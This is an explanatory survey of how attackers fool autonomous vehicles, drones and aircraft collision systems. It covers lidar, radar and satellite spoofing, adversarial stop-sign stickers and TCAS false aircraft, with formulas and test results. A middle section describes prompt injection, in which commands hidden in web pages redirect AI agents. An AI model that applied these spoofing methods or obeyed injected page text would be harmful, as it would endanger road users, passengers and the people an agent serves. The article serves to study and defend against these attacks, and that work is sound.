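# How adversaries exploit what autonomous systems perceive to make them fail

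## How does a machine turn what it senses into action, and what can an outsider change?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a person approving each one. Examples include robotaxis, survey drones, AI models that screen incoming files and some modern weapons. The system's software builds a description of the world from sensor readings and acts on it. Anyone who can alter that description can change what the system does, often without touching the computer.

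Researchers have studied this weakness in road vehicles since about 2017. A paper that year argued that doctored objects posed little threat to self-driving cars, but in 2018 two other papers demonstrated physical attacks that fooled camera software. Two later surveys, both labelled *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), cover this research. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected 53 papers, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) selected 121, on drones and ground robots as well as cars.

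### From sensor reading to steering

A robotaxi is driving down a city street, and a van has broken down in its lane 60 metres ahead. The car's cameras record colour and shape. Its lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure distance, and its radar does the same with radio waves. A satellite receiver and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and turning, help locate the car. An attacker can spoof any of these instruments, which means sending it a counterfeit signal that it accepts as real, such as a laser pulse timed to look like a lidar echo or a forged satellite signal.

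Perception is the software that turns these readings into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of objects and their positions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that merges camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects and their meaning. Combining data from several sensors is called sensor fusion. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the component breaks the scene into dozens of individual objects, and Waymo tuned it for speed because milliseconds matter when something emerges from behind a parked car. The entry for the van might be "vehicle, stationary, 60 metres, own lane". An outsider can disrupt perception with an adversarial example, an input designed to make a learned model give a wrong answer. A pattern printed on the van's rear doors might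 make the detector miss the van.

Tracking software links detections from moment to moment, so that the van at 60 metres and the van at 55 metres count as one object with a history. Trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection, which weakens many brief attacks, but they also rely on the object's label. Zhang and colleagues ran recorded driving data through a detector, a tracker and a path predictor, and flipped one nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle". The tracker opened a new record for the supposed motorcycle. After half a second it discarded the original record, and the new one was too short to support any prediction, so the car had no predicted path even though it was in view. The experiment shows the effect of a wrong label, but not whether someone at the roadside could produce that label on cue against a moving vehicle.

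Prediction software then estimates where each tracked object will go in the next few seconds. It should predict, for example, that a broken-down van will stay where it is. An outsider can disturb this stage by driving their own car along a path designed to mislead the software, or by placing objects around a parked car so that small lidar errors make it seem about to move. One team used the second method to make a vehicle brake hard for a stationary car. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this would work on every system, because Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, does not predict paths for objects that barely move.

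The planner is the software that uses the description to decide what to do. It may slow the car, steer it round the van, or, if it cannot continue safely, put it into a fallback state, such as stopping or calling a person. Ordinary objects in well-chosen places can make a planner brake or detour needlessly. Control software then converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. An outsider has little direct influence over this last step in a car, but more in a drone. A drone's control software relies heavily on inertial readings to keep it level, adjusting 400 times a second in one common design, and sound of the right frequency can corrupt those readings.

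Commercial systems blur these stages. Waymo uses one large model whose parts exchange learned numerical codes, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road features, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path. A slower vision-language model, trained on images and text together, works alongside the fast component and interprets the meaning of a scene. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are physically clear, this model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo (2026) described the same fast-and-slow design in August. Zhang and colleagues excluded designs built on such large models from their survey, so their findings on how errors spread apply to Waymo's cars only by analogy.

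Fooling one stage may not change how the car drives. A van missing from the lidar data may still appear in the camera data, and fusion then keeps it on the list. The later stages can also enlarge an error. Zhang and colleagues consider a ghost car that an attacker creates with laser pulses. The ghost has to appear very close to cause hard braking directly, but a ghost within 5 metres is difficult to produce against modern lidar. An attacker may do better with a ghost at medium range that moves consistently over many frames. The tracker gives it a history, the predictor extends its path into the robotaxi's lane, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

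Few experiments follow an attack this far from sensing to action. Of 59 attacks on object detection or self-location in that survey, researchers had tried only four against sensor fusion. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the attack and defence work they reviewed measured the behaviour of a whole vehicle. They also tested attacks on stop-sign detection in simulation, across 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the results for the detector often contradicted those for the car. A high success rate against a detector is therefore weak evidence that a car would crash.

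### Three routes for an outsider

An outsider can work by false signal, by misrecognition or by triggered rule.

A false signal makes a sensor detect something that is not there or miss something that is. For example, laser pulses aimed at a lidar can make it detect a car on an empty road.

Misrecognition occurs when a sensor accurately records a real object but the software interprets the recording wrongly. For example, if someone puts stickers on a stop sign, the camera records both the sign and the stickers, but the software doesn't detect a stop sign, so the car drives through.

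A triggered rule involves no mistake of perception. If someone sets a traffic cone in an open lane, the software correctly reports a cone and the car stops. The car is following a withholding rule, which makes a system refrain from its function when it perceives a certain cue.

The routes call for different remedies. A receiver that can authenticate its signals will reject forgeries but won't help with stickers, where better recognition software does help. Neither helps with the cone, because the car describes the street accurately but follows a rule that wrongly assumes whoever put the cone there had a reason to close the lane.

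Academic research has overwhelmingly focused on the other two routes. Shen and colleagues found that more than 86 per cent of the work targeted perception and none targeted prediction or planning. The later catalogue by Zhang and colleagues lists more than thirty kinds of attack, only one of which uses real objects to exploit the planner itself. This imbalance reflects what researchers chose to study, not how easy each attack is for people in the street. The routes can also be combined. One team used a printed patch together with sound waves aimed at a camera's stabiliser, and the software failed only when both were present.

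### The same flaw by accident and by design

On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Nobody had tampered with anything. The US National Transportation Safety Board, the NTSB, reconstructed what the software recorded as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour:

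| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
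| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected her more than five seconds before the crash and tracked her until impact. But each time it changed her label, the software predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it kept treating a person steadily crossing the road as something standing still or travelling along it. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

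Zhang and colleagues exploited nearly the same flaw by deliberately flipping a label. In Tempe, the failure took a chance combination of darkness, a bicycle pushed from the side and a place with no crosswalk. An attacker who knew of the flaw would choose the junction and the time, and could return the next day.

That freedom undermines the usual safety calculations. If a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle once in a thousand times, for unrelated reasons, both will miss it about once in a million times. But if someone builds an object that defeats both, as one team in the surveyed literature did, the misses happen together and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, judge from earlier studies that extra sensors protect against random attacks but not against one aimed at a particular sensor the attacker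 already understands. Mileage records have the same limitation. Waymo reports well over 100 million driverless miles and more than a ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Even taken at face value, those figures describe ordinary traffic and don't show how the cars would fare against someone trying to cause a crash.

Attackers face difficulties too, because weather and lighting spoil patterns they optimised indoors, and they rarely know the target's exact equipment. Many attacks also have to last, and in one study that Zhang and colleagues cite, sustaining a false prediction for six frames was much harder than producing it in one.

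### Acting wrongly and failing to act

A wrongful action is something the system does but should not have done, such as driving through a stop sign. In wrongful withholding, the system does not perform its intended function when it should, as when a robotaxi stops on an empty road. Because a robotaxi's function is to drive, a needless stop counts as withholding, and driving into a pedestrian counts as wrongful action, even though one might loosely say that the car "failed to brake".

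The Tempe car shows a designer trading one error for the other. When its software detected an emergency it held back braking for one second, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, which would have thrown the car into violent manoeuvres for no reason. At the speed of the crash, a second is about 19 metres of road. (The pause was not the whole cause. By the time it began, the system's braking limits no longer allowed it to avoid the collision, and the design ruled out full braking merely to soften one.)

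A simplified calculation shows why the trade-off between collisions and needless stops is hard to escape. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence available, that an obstacle is real, and let *C* and *S* be the harm done by a collision and by a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *S*/(*S* + *C*). If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop for anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. With a higher threshold, the car makes fewer needless stops but hits more real obstacles, and a lower threshold has the opposite effect. Better sensors or software can reduce both errors at once by distinguishing real obstacles from false ones more accurately.

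This calculation is simplified, since real planners can slow down before they stop. Even so, caution makes crashes harder to cause and stoppages easier. An attacker can halt the cautious car just by raising *p* above 1 per cent, but to make it hit something real, they must push *p* below 1 per cent for an obstacle in plain view.

### What attackers know and what they want

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and the model's structure. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's structure but not its parameters.

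Two-thirds of the road-vehicle attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed assumed full knowledge of the system, and only 9 per cent were black-box. This is reasonable, because a defence that survives the best-informed attacker should survive the rest, but many published attacks therefore assume information that an outsider would not have. One attack, which distorts lidar data with forged satellite signals, requires the victim's own lidar image. An outsider can close part of the gap by building a substitute model, designing the attack on that and hoping it works on the real system. To exploit a triggered rule, an outsider may need no model at all, because watching robotaxis for an afternoon reveals some of the things they stop for.

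Attackers also have different aims. Some want to cause a crash, or a traffic violation that embarrasses the operator. Others want to cause delay, because a false obstacle or a permanent false red light can strand a car and block the street behind it. Others want to escape detection, for example by wearing clothing with a pattern that defeats a person-detector or by altering a malicious file to pass a scanner.

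Security specialists usually sort such aims into integrity violations, where the system gives wrong outputs, and availability breakdowns, where users cannot get timely and reliable service. Delay has features of both. Shen and colleagues classify the false red light as an integrity violation because the traffic-light detector promptly gives a wrong output, but the passenger still loses the service. With the cone in the open lane, the car stays stopped even though every component responds promptly and correctly.

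### When the surroundings are files and web pages

The chain from sensing to action also applies to an AI model that works on documents. NIST notes that developers now let language models act as agents that browse the web or type commands into a computer. For such an agent, fetching a page is the equivalent of a sensor reading. Software converts the page into text for the model, which corresponds to detection, and stored notes from earlier steps correspond to tracking. The model then chooses its next step and issues a command, such as opening a link or deleting a file. The parallel is weakest in the middle of the chain, where a single model does what several separate programs do in a conventional driving system.

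Google DeepMind researchers similarly sort "agent traps" by target, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*: perception, reasoning, memory, action, interactions between agents, and the human supervisor. The researchers compare the traps to doctored traffic signs. One of them says that every type has a documented demonstration, though this would show only that such attacks are feasible, not how often they occur. Security Boulevard's *The Web Is Full of Traps* (2026) explains that attacks on perception hide commands in parts of a page that human visitors never see, such as comments, metadata or invisible elements.

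Hidden commands of this kind are a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that an AI model reads to make the model treat it as an instruction. A conventional driving system has a partial safeguard, because road signs and steering commands reach it in different forms and through different software. A language model, however, receives both its owner's orders and a stranger's web page as text.

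The three routes also carry over. A forged sender's address is a false signal. A malicious program altered until a scanner passes it as harmless has been misrecognized. A harmless document that mentions a forbidden topic can trigger a safety rule that stops the model from processing the file.

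## How can false signals be fed to a machine's sensors?

A sensor recognises a signal by physical properties such as its wavelength and time of arrival, and usually cannot check who sent it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) attributes spoofing to this inability. A forged signal travels over the same physical channel as a genuine one, so the sensor accepts both.

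### What each sensor measures

A lidar pulse that returns after time *t* has covered the distance to the object twice. Light travels at *c*, about 300 million metres per second, so the object's distance is

*d* = *ct*/2.

A lidar pulse takes 400 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to reach a van 60 metres ahead and return. If an attacker sends a pulse of the same wavelength that is stronger than the real echo and arrives 100 nanoseconds before it, the lidar records 300 nanoseconds and places that part of the van at 45 metres. If the attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds late, the lidar places it at 75 metres. A timing shift of Δ*t* moves the point by *c*Δ*t*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, or 15 metres for every 100 nanoseconds. The point moves only along the beam, because the lidar takes the direction from where it aimed the beam.

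An attacker can fake a late echo by detecting the lidar's pulse, waiting, and sending one back. This method cannot make an object appear closer than the attacker's device, because the pulse has already spent time travelling there. To make something appear nearer, the attacker has to predict when the lidar's next pulse will arrive and fire before it does. Older lidars fire in a fixed sequence, so an attacker who detects one pulse can work out when the next will come.

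Car radar measures delay less directly. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, describe the standard design, which transmits a radio tone of steadily changing frequency, called a chirp, and compares the echo with the tone going out at that moment. The longer the echo takes, the more the two frequencies differ. If the chirp rises by 20 megahertz every microsecond and the van's echo takes 0.4 microseconds to return, the difference is 8 megahertz. A forged chirp that makes the difference 6 megahertz makes the van appear to be 45 metres away. Radar also uses the change in the echo's frequency caused by motion to measure speed, so a convincing forgery needs a plausible speed as well as a plausible distance.

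Ultrasonic sensors, which help cars park, measure distance by timing echoes. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so an echo that arrives one millisecond early makes a wall appear 17 centimetres closer.

A camera records the light that enters its lens, so an attacker can project extra light into the scene or dazzle the camera with a strong beam. Some cameras also respond to infrared light, which people cannot see. Khan and colleagues combined an infrared laser attack with lidar spoofing to create phantom objects that would evade checks on a single sensor, though only in a digital simulation.

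An inertial unit needs no signal from outside, but sound can disturb it because the tiny moving parts it uses to sense motion vibrate at certain pitches. The errors grow quickly because software adds up the acceleration readings to estimate speed, and then the speeds to estimate position. A constant false acceleration *a* produces a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*. With a false acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared, the error is 5 metres after ten seconds and 180 metres after a minute.

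### Jamming and spoofing a satellite receiver

Satellite positioning also depends on timing, but the signal travels one way. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time of transmission. For satellite *i*, at position *s*ᵢ, the receiver measures an apparent distance

ρᵢ = |*x* − *s*ᵢ| + *cb*,

where *x* is the receiver's own position and *b* is the error of its clock. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

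A 100-nanosecond delay in one satellite's signal adds 30 metres to the apparent distance, twice the shift that the same delay causes in lidar. But adding the same delay to every signal doesn't change the calculated position, because the equations count it as part of *b*. A spoofer therefore has to imitate several satellites at once and adjust each signal's delay separately, so that the delays are all consistent with one false position.

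Jamming is cruder than spoofing. The attacker transmits radio noise that drowns out the satellites' signals, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A jammed receiver typically loses its position, so the vehicle can switch to other sensors or enter its fallback state. A drone may then land where it is and abandon its job, which is wrongful withholding. A spoofed receiver reports a false position as valid, so the drone may fly off course while its software registers no fault.

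The damage a false satellite position can do depends on what other positioning data the vehicle has. According to Zhang and colleagues, drones and small ground robots usually take their global position from satellites or a stored map of obstacles, and estimate their movement from inertial units and other onboard sensors. Self-driving cars need to know which lane they are in, so they use detailed maps and rely more heavily on sensor fusion. A car therefore has more data that can contradict a false satellite position.

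A machine can estimate its own movement by lining up successive lidar scans while it builds a map, a method called SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). False lidar points can misalign the scans, which corrupts the estimate. Earlier attacks often failed in city streets and indoors, where there are many real features to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) succeeded much more often in such places by tailoring the shape of the false points, and how they changed over time, to the software's matching method.

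### Adding, hiding and blinding

An attacker can make a car seem to appear on an empty road by adding false lidar points in the shape of a car. The false car may need to last only a few frames to cause hard braking. Hiding a real car takes longer, because tracking software tolerates brief gaps in detection and the autonomous vehicle can still stop if it detects the car in time.

An attacker can hide a pedestrian by making the lidar points on their body appear so close to the sensor that it discards them, since most lidars ignore very short measurements as unreliable. This requires exact timing, but another method, called high-frequency removal, does not. The attacker sends pulses at a much higher rate than the lidar fires its own, so every measurement in the targeted part of the view picks up a counterfeit pulse at a random moment. Each point then appears at a random distance between zero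 and *c*/2*f*, where *c* is the speed of light and *f* is the number of counterfeit pulses per second. At a million pulses per second, the maximum distance is 150 metres. This scatters the points that would have formed the pedestrian's outline, so the software doesn't detect the pedestrian.

The same flood blinds the sensor when it covers a wider part of the view. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) treats this as a form of jamming. An older blinding method, which used a continuous beam, was far weaker. In the published demonstration, it hid a metal plate about 40 centimetres across for less than four seconds. The attacker may not need a laser. According to its abstract, *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigates electromagnetic interference that reaches the lidar's receiving circuit, internal monitoring sensors or beam-steering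 parts.

Adding a fake object usually makes the car stop needlessly, while hiding a real one usually leads to a collision. Blinding the lidar can cause either, depending on whether the car stops or keeps driving when its lidar fails.

### Ghost cars and older lidars

Researchers first injected false lidar points in 2015 by relaying the sensor's pulses. In 2017, another team predicted the pulses and made false points appear closer to the sensor than the team's equipment was. Neither experiment established whether a driving system would report the points as an obstacle.

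Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested an attack on a Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning lidar with 16 lasers, and the Apollo driving software. Their first attempts, which used fake walls and other shapes at various angles, all failed. Their equipment could cover only 8 degrees of the lidar's horizontal view, too little to imitate a car close ahead.

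They then searched the patterns their laser could produce for ones that the detector would mistake for an obstacle about 5 metres away. A standard optimisation method succeeded only 30 per cent of the time, because it tended to settle on a pattern that no small change could improve, even when a very different pattern would have worked. When they also sampled many different placements, the success rate rose to about 75 per cent. The attack required full knowledge of the detector. In Apollo's simulator, it made one car brake suddenly and another stay stopped at a junction.

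Later papers commonly assumed, based on the VLP-16 lidar, that an attacker could inject about 200 points in any chosen pattern. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on nine lidars, six of them newer designs, in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*.

Earlier papers had underestimated what an attacker could do to the VLP-16. With better optics and electronics, the team injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees, at distances of 2 to 10 metres. Daylight didn't weaken the attack, contrary to an earlier report. A real car close ahead appears as only about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so an attacker with this equipment can fake the whole car without exploiting a quirk of the detector. Defences that look for objects with suspiciously few points would be ineffective against this attack.

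Those papers had overestimated what an attacker could do to the other lidars. The team measured injection on seven models and could place a pattern of their choice only on the VLP-16. A related older model fires two lasers at once, so every false point appeared with a second one at the same distance. The newer models randomise the time between pulses or give their pulses a recognisable signature (fingerprinting). Manufacturers added these features to stop nearby lidars interfering with each other, but the features also prevent an attacker from predicting the next pulse. On the Livox Horizon, random timing scattered false points with a standard deviation of 26 metres, enough to destroy the shape of a car.

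The researchers then applied these errors to recorded driving data and tested the results on several detectors. Without random timing, a ghost car succeeded 80 to 100 per cent of the time against five detectors trained on the same dataset. With it, the averages fell to between 16 and 34 per cent. But when they trained one detector design on a different dataset, nuScenes, the ghost still succeeded every time. That detector would report a car from as few as ten points. (The study counted any overlap between a detected object and the intended ghost as a success, which is generous to the attacker.)

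Fingerprinting gave almost no protection against attacks that create ghost cars, but a good deal against attacks that hide real ones. It left about 100 points open to attack, and the average success rate fell by only 3 per cent for creating a ghost, compared with 63 per cent for hiding a car. A hundred false points can look like a car, but removing a hundred points from a real car leaves most of it in view. A detector that needs little evidence to report a car is therefore easier to fool with a ghost, but it is also harder to hide a real car from it.

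Random timing was a weaker defence against hiding objects, because the high-frequency flood does not depend on predicting when the lidar fires. The flood removed thousands of points from most of the newer lidars that relied on random timing. One exception lost only 28 points, because the team had no laser that matched its unusual wavelength. In an outdoor test, the flood hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

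### Attacks on moving cars

Before 2025, physical tests of lidar spoofing reached at most 5 km/h and a range of 15 metres. Aiming is hard at longer range because the lidar occupies only a tiny part of a camera image and a small error makes the beam miss by metres. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that found an approaching lidar by its infrared light and could aim at a car from 110 metres away.

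Researchers also developed a stronger flood of laser pulses to defeat fingerprinting. The lidar's signature probably lies in the interval between two pulses, so a faster flood is more likely to match it by chance, but firing faster overheats the attacker's laser. The new version fires only while the lidar is scanning the target, so the laser can cool between scans. In stationary tests on two fingerprinted lidars, it removed 96 to 100 per cent of points in a region 20 degrees wide, while the ordinary flood removed at most about 20 per cent.

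The road tests took place on a flat, straight private road:

| Lidar | Driver and speed | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livox Horizon, random timing | Person, 60 km/h | Hide a pedestrian | 96 to 100% success from 70 m down to 20 m, then 85% |
| Hesai AT128, fingerprinting | Person, 60 km/h | Hide a pedestrian | 100% beyond 40 m, 87% at 30–40 m, 50% at 20–30 m |
| Velodyne VLP-32c, older design | Person, 60 km/h | Add a wall | About 1,000 false points at 20–30 m |
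| Velodyne VLP-32c, older design | Autoware software, 5 km/h | Hide an inflatable car | The vehicle hit it |
| Velodyne VLP-32c, older design | Autoware software, 15 km/h | Add a wall | The vehicle stopped until the attack ended |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting any reaction time. If its software first detects a pedestrian at that distance, the car will probably stop too late. The Horizon result is therefore serious, and the attack was no less effective at higher speeds.

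The AT128 result is harder to interpret because, even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49 per cent of the time at 20 to 30 metres. A 50 per cent attack success rate at that range is no better than the detector's ordinary failure rate. Beyond 50 metres, the detector found the pedestrian every time without an attack, so the attack clearly caused the failures at that distance.

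No test combined high speed with self-driving software. A person drove in all the 60 km/h runs, and the pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane. Autoware, an open-source driving system, stopped 7 metres short of the inflatable car without an attack and crashed into it during one, but it was travelling at walking pace and using an older lidar. A robotaxi with cameras and radar might still detect an obstacle missing from its lidar data. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reply that current systems depend heavily on lidar, and that several roadside devices could attack several lidars at once, though they did not test such an attack.

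The researchers warned companies before publication. They see no major technical barrier to an attack on a public road, although the equipment is expensive. So far, the lidar evidence comes from laboratories, closed roads and simulations. Khan and colleagues name limited real-world testing as one of the main gaps in the field.

### False aircraft and collision alarms

In aviation, a false signal can directly trigger a safety rule. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence against mid-air collisions. It is mandatory in the EU and the US for practically every plane that weighs more than 5,700 kilograms or carries more than 19 passengers (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, *On a Collision Course*, 2024). TCAS exchanges radio messages with nearby aircraft. If it calculates that one is on a collision course, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots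 how to avoid it, for example by climbing or descending.

*Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) explains that pilots must obey a collision-avoidance instruction immediately, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else. The rule exists because there may be no time to check. As a result, a false aircraft can change a plane's path before anyone has looked out of the window for it.

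TCAS estimates distance from the delay between its query and the other aircraft's reply. It has to allow for the time the other aircraft's equipment takes to respond. In Mode C, an older radio protocol that TCAS still supports, that allowance is 3 microseconds, according to slides from *Unknown Target*. If a reply arrives after time *t*, the calculated distance is

*d* = *c*(*t* − 3 microseconds)/2.

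A transmitter that replies to a query 2 microseconds too soon appears 300 metres closer than it is. If it replies the instant the query arrives, it can appear up to 450 metres closer. If it replies late, it can appear farther away.

*On a Collision Course*, a 2024 study, focused on Mode S, the main protocol on which TCAS relies. According to its abstract, the team tested its attacks on a certified aircraft system, so the evidence goes beyond simulation. One attack put non-existent aircraft on the traffic display that appeared to be on a collision course, according to the University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners*.

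On January 21, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released an advisory on the findings, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (CISA, 2025). It describes two flaws that affect TCAS II version 7.1 and earlier. The first lets an attacker create false aircraft and possibly trigger unwanted resolution advisories. The attacker needs a programmable radio and custom processing fast enough to answer within the expected delay. CISA rated the attack as highly complex and said no mitigation was available.

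The second flaw instead lets an attacker switch off resolution advisories by impersonating a ground station and telling the system to use its lowest sensitivity. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators, explains that the sensitivity command exists to reduce nuisance alerts at some airports. The attack works only on aircraft whose transponders, the radios that answer queries, predate a particular technical standard. Operators can remove the flaw by upgrading the transponder or moving to ACAS X, the successor to TCAS.

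The attacker has to be within radio range, because neither attack works over the internet. CISA concluded that both flaws required very specific conditions and were unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory. It had received no reports of anyone doing so.

Less than six weeks later, on March 1, 2025, ten aircraft approaching Washington National Airport received false alerts over three hours, and three abandoned their landings, according to *Unknown Target* (2026), Conference Intel's summary of a talk by Longo. No pilot could see the aircraft that had apparently triggered the alerts. Longo's team used public flight data to estimate where the signals came from, and argued that this may have been the first real attack on TCAS.

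The team also described a new way to inject false aircraft through Mode C. This gives some reason to doubt CISA's view that the danger was confined to the laboratory, but it does not prove that someone attacked the aircraft in Washington. Flight data can help locate a transmitter without showing whether its operator meant to cause the alerts. OPSGROUP found no indication that anyone had exploited the sensitivity flaw.

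## How can objects and images fool the software that recognises them?

The software that labels camera images can mislabel them because it is a learned model. Its developers show it many labelled images and adjust its parameters until it labels most of them correctly. A model that labels ordinary images well may still mislabel images that someone has designed to cause an error.

### Crossing a decision boundary

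A recognition model receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness. The image is therefore a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The model divides that space into regions, one for each label, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. To make an adversarial example, an attacker starts with an image in the "stop sign" region and looks for a small change that moves it across the boundary.

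A very simple model shows why a small change can be enough. Suppose the model multiplies each brightness *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results and a constant *b*:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

The model reports a stop sign whenever its score, *s*, is positive. Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a particular stop sign scores 2. An attacker who knows the weights can lower every brightness that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raise all the others by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 3.1, to −1.1. The model no longer reports a stop sign, although no brightness has changed by more than 1 per cent of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.06. A model can therefore recognise a sign despite camera noise but miss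 it when an attacker has chosen equally small changes.

Modern networks have curved boundaries, but over a short enough distance a flat surface approximates them well. An attacker can calculate which way to change each pixel, take a small step and calculate again. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, express the search for a single image *x* as finding the change *δ* that minimises

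*λ*‖*δ*‖ + *J*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*′).

Here *f* is the model, *y*′ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and *J* measures how far the model's output is from that label. The term ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, and *λ* sets how much the attacker cares about keeping it small. (Certified defences come with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the label.)

### Designing a pattern that survives printing

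A change designed for one digital photograph rarely works on a real sign. As a car approaches, the sign grows in the image and the viewing angle shifts. The light varies, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and a camera may not pick up very faint changes. The attacker also controls only the sign, not the background.

Eykholt and colleagues built these difficulties into the search. Their method finds one pattern *δ* that minimises

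*λ*‖*M*·*δ*‖ + *N* + average over *i* of *J*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ(*M*·*δ*)), *y*′).

The images *x*ᵢ show the same sign at many distances and angles and in different light. Some are photographs and others are computer-altered versions with changed brightness, cropping or shape. *T*ᵢ distorts the pattern to match each view, so if the sign appears tilted, the pattern tilts too. The mask *M*, shaped to resemble graffiti, confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign. Because the last term is an average, a pattern that works only from straight ahead scores badly.

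The term *N* penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. For each colour in the pattern, the method multiplies its distances from all the printable colours, then adds up these products. A printable colour has a distance of zero from itself, so its product is zero and it adds nothing to the penalty.

The result was a set of black and white stickers, plainly visible but easy to mistake for vandalism. The team put them on a real stop sign and tested a classifier they had trained on 17 types of US road sign. In stationary tests from 5 to 40 feet away, the classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every image. In a drive-by test, with a smartphone camera on a car travelling at up to 20 mph, it gave that label in 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames. Another design, made to look like the words "love" and "hate" scrawled on the sign, succeeded in two-thirds of the stationary images.

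### The stop-sign dispute

The researchers had cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. This step became the centre of a dispute with a group at the University of Illinois, who had reported in 2017 that they could not build a physical stop sign that fooled a detector. OpenAI researchers had answered that report with a picture of a cat that fooled a classifier at many sizes and angles.

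In October 2017 the Illinois group tested an early version of the sticker and poster attacks by running the other team's images and videos through two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found the doctored signs about as well as ordinary ones. They missed some small, distant signs, with or without the pattern.

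A classifier gives an entire image one label, while a detector proposes boxes that may contain objects in a scene and labels each box. A car needs a detector because its camera captures whole scenes rather than cropped pictures of signs. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping by hand had removed most of the variation in size and angle that a real pattern would have to withstand. Detectors place their boxes imprecisely, so the pattern would appear in a slightly different position each time. Detectors can also use the sign's surroundings, and they process higher-resolution images than the 32-by-32 ones in the sticker experiment, which gave an attacker fewer pixels to alter.

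Imprecise boxes were probably only part of the explanation. When Eykholt and colleagues later replaced their careful crops with partly random ones, the sticker attack still produced its intended label in 70 per cent of cases on one classifier and 60 per cent on another. The two classifiers failed to recognise the stop sign in 90 and 100 per cent of cases, which is dangerous whatever the wrong label.

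Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced evidence of a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. That evidence was missing for only a few more months. In December 2017, members of the same group published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. In April 2018, *ShapeShifter* described a physical attack on Faster R-CNN that used patterns a person would probably notice, though without mistaking the sign for anything else.

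The sticker team then attacked detectors too. YOLO v2, the version they chose, divides an image into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes in each, or 1,805 in all. To hide a stop sign, a pattern has to keep the stop-sign probability below the detection threshold in every one of them. The attacker therefore minimises the largest of these probabilities:

max over all cells *s* and boxes *b* of *P*(*s*, *b*, stop sign).

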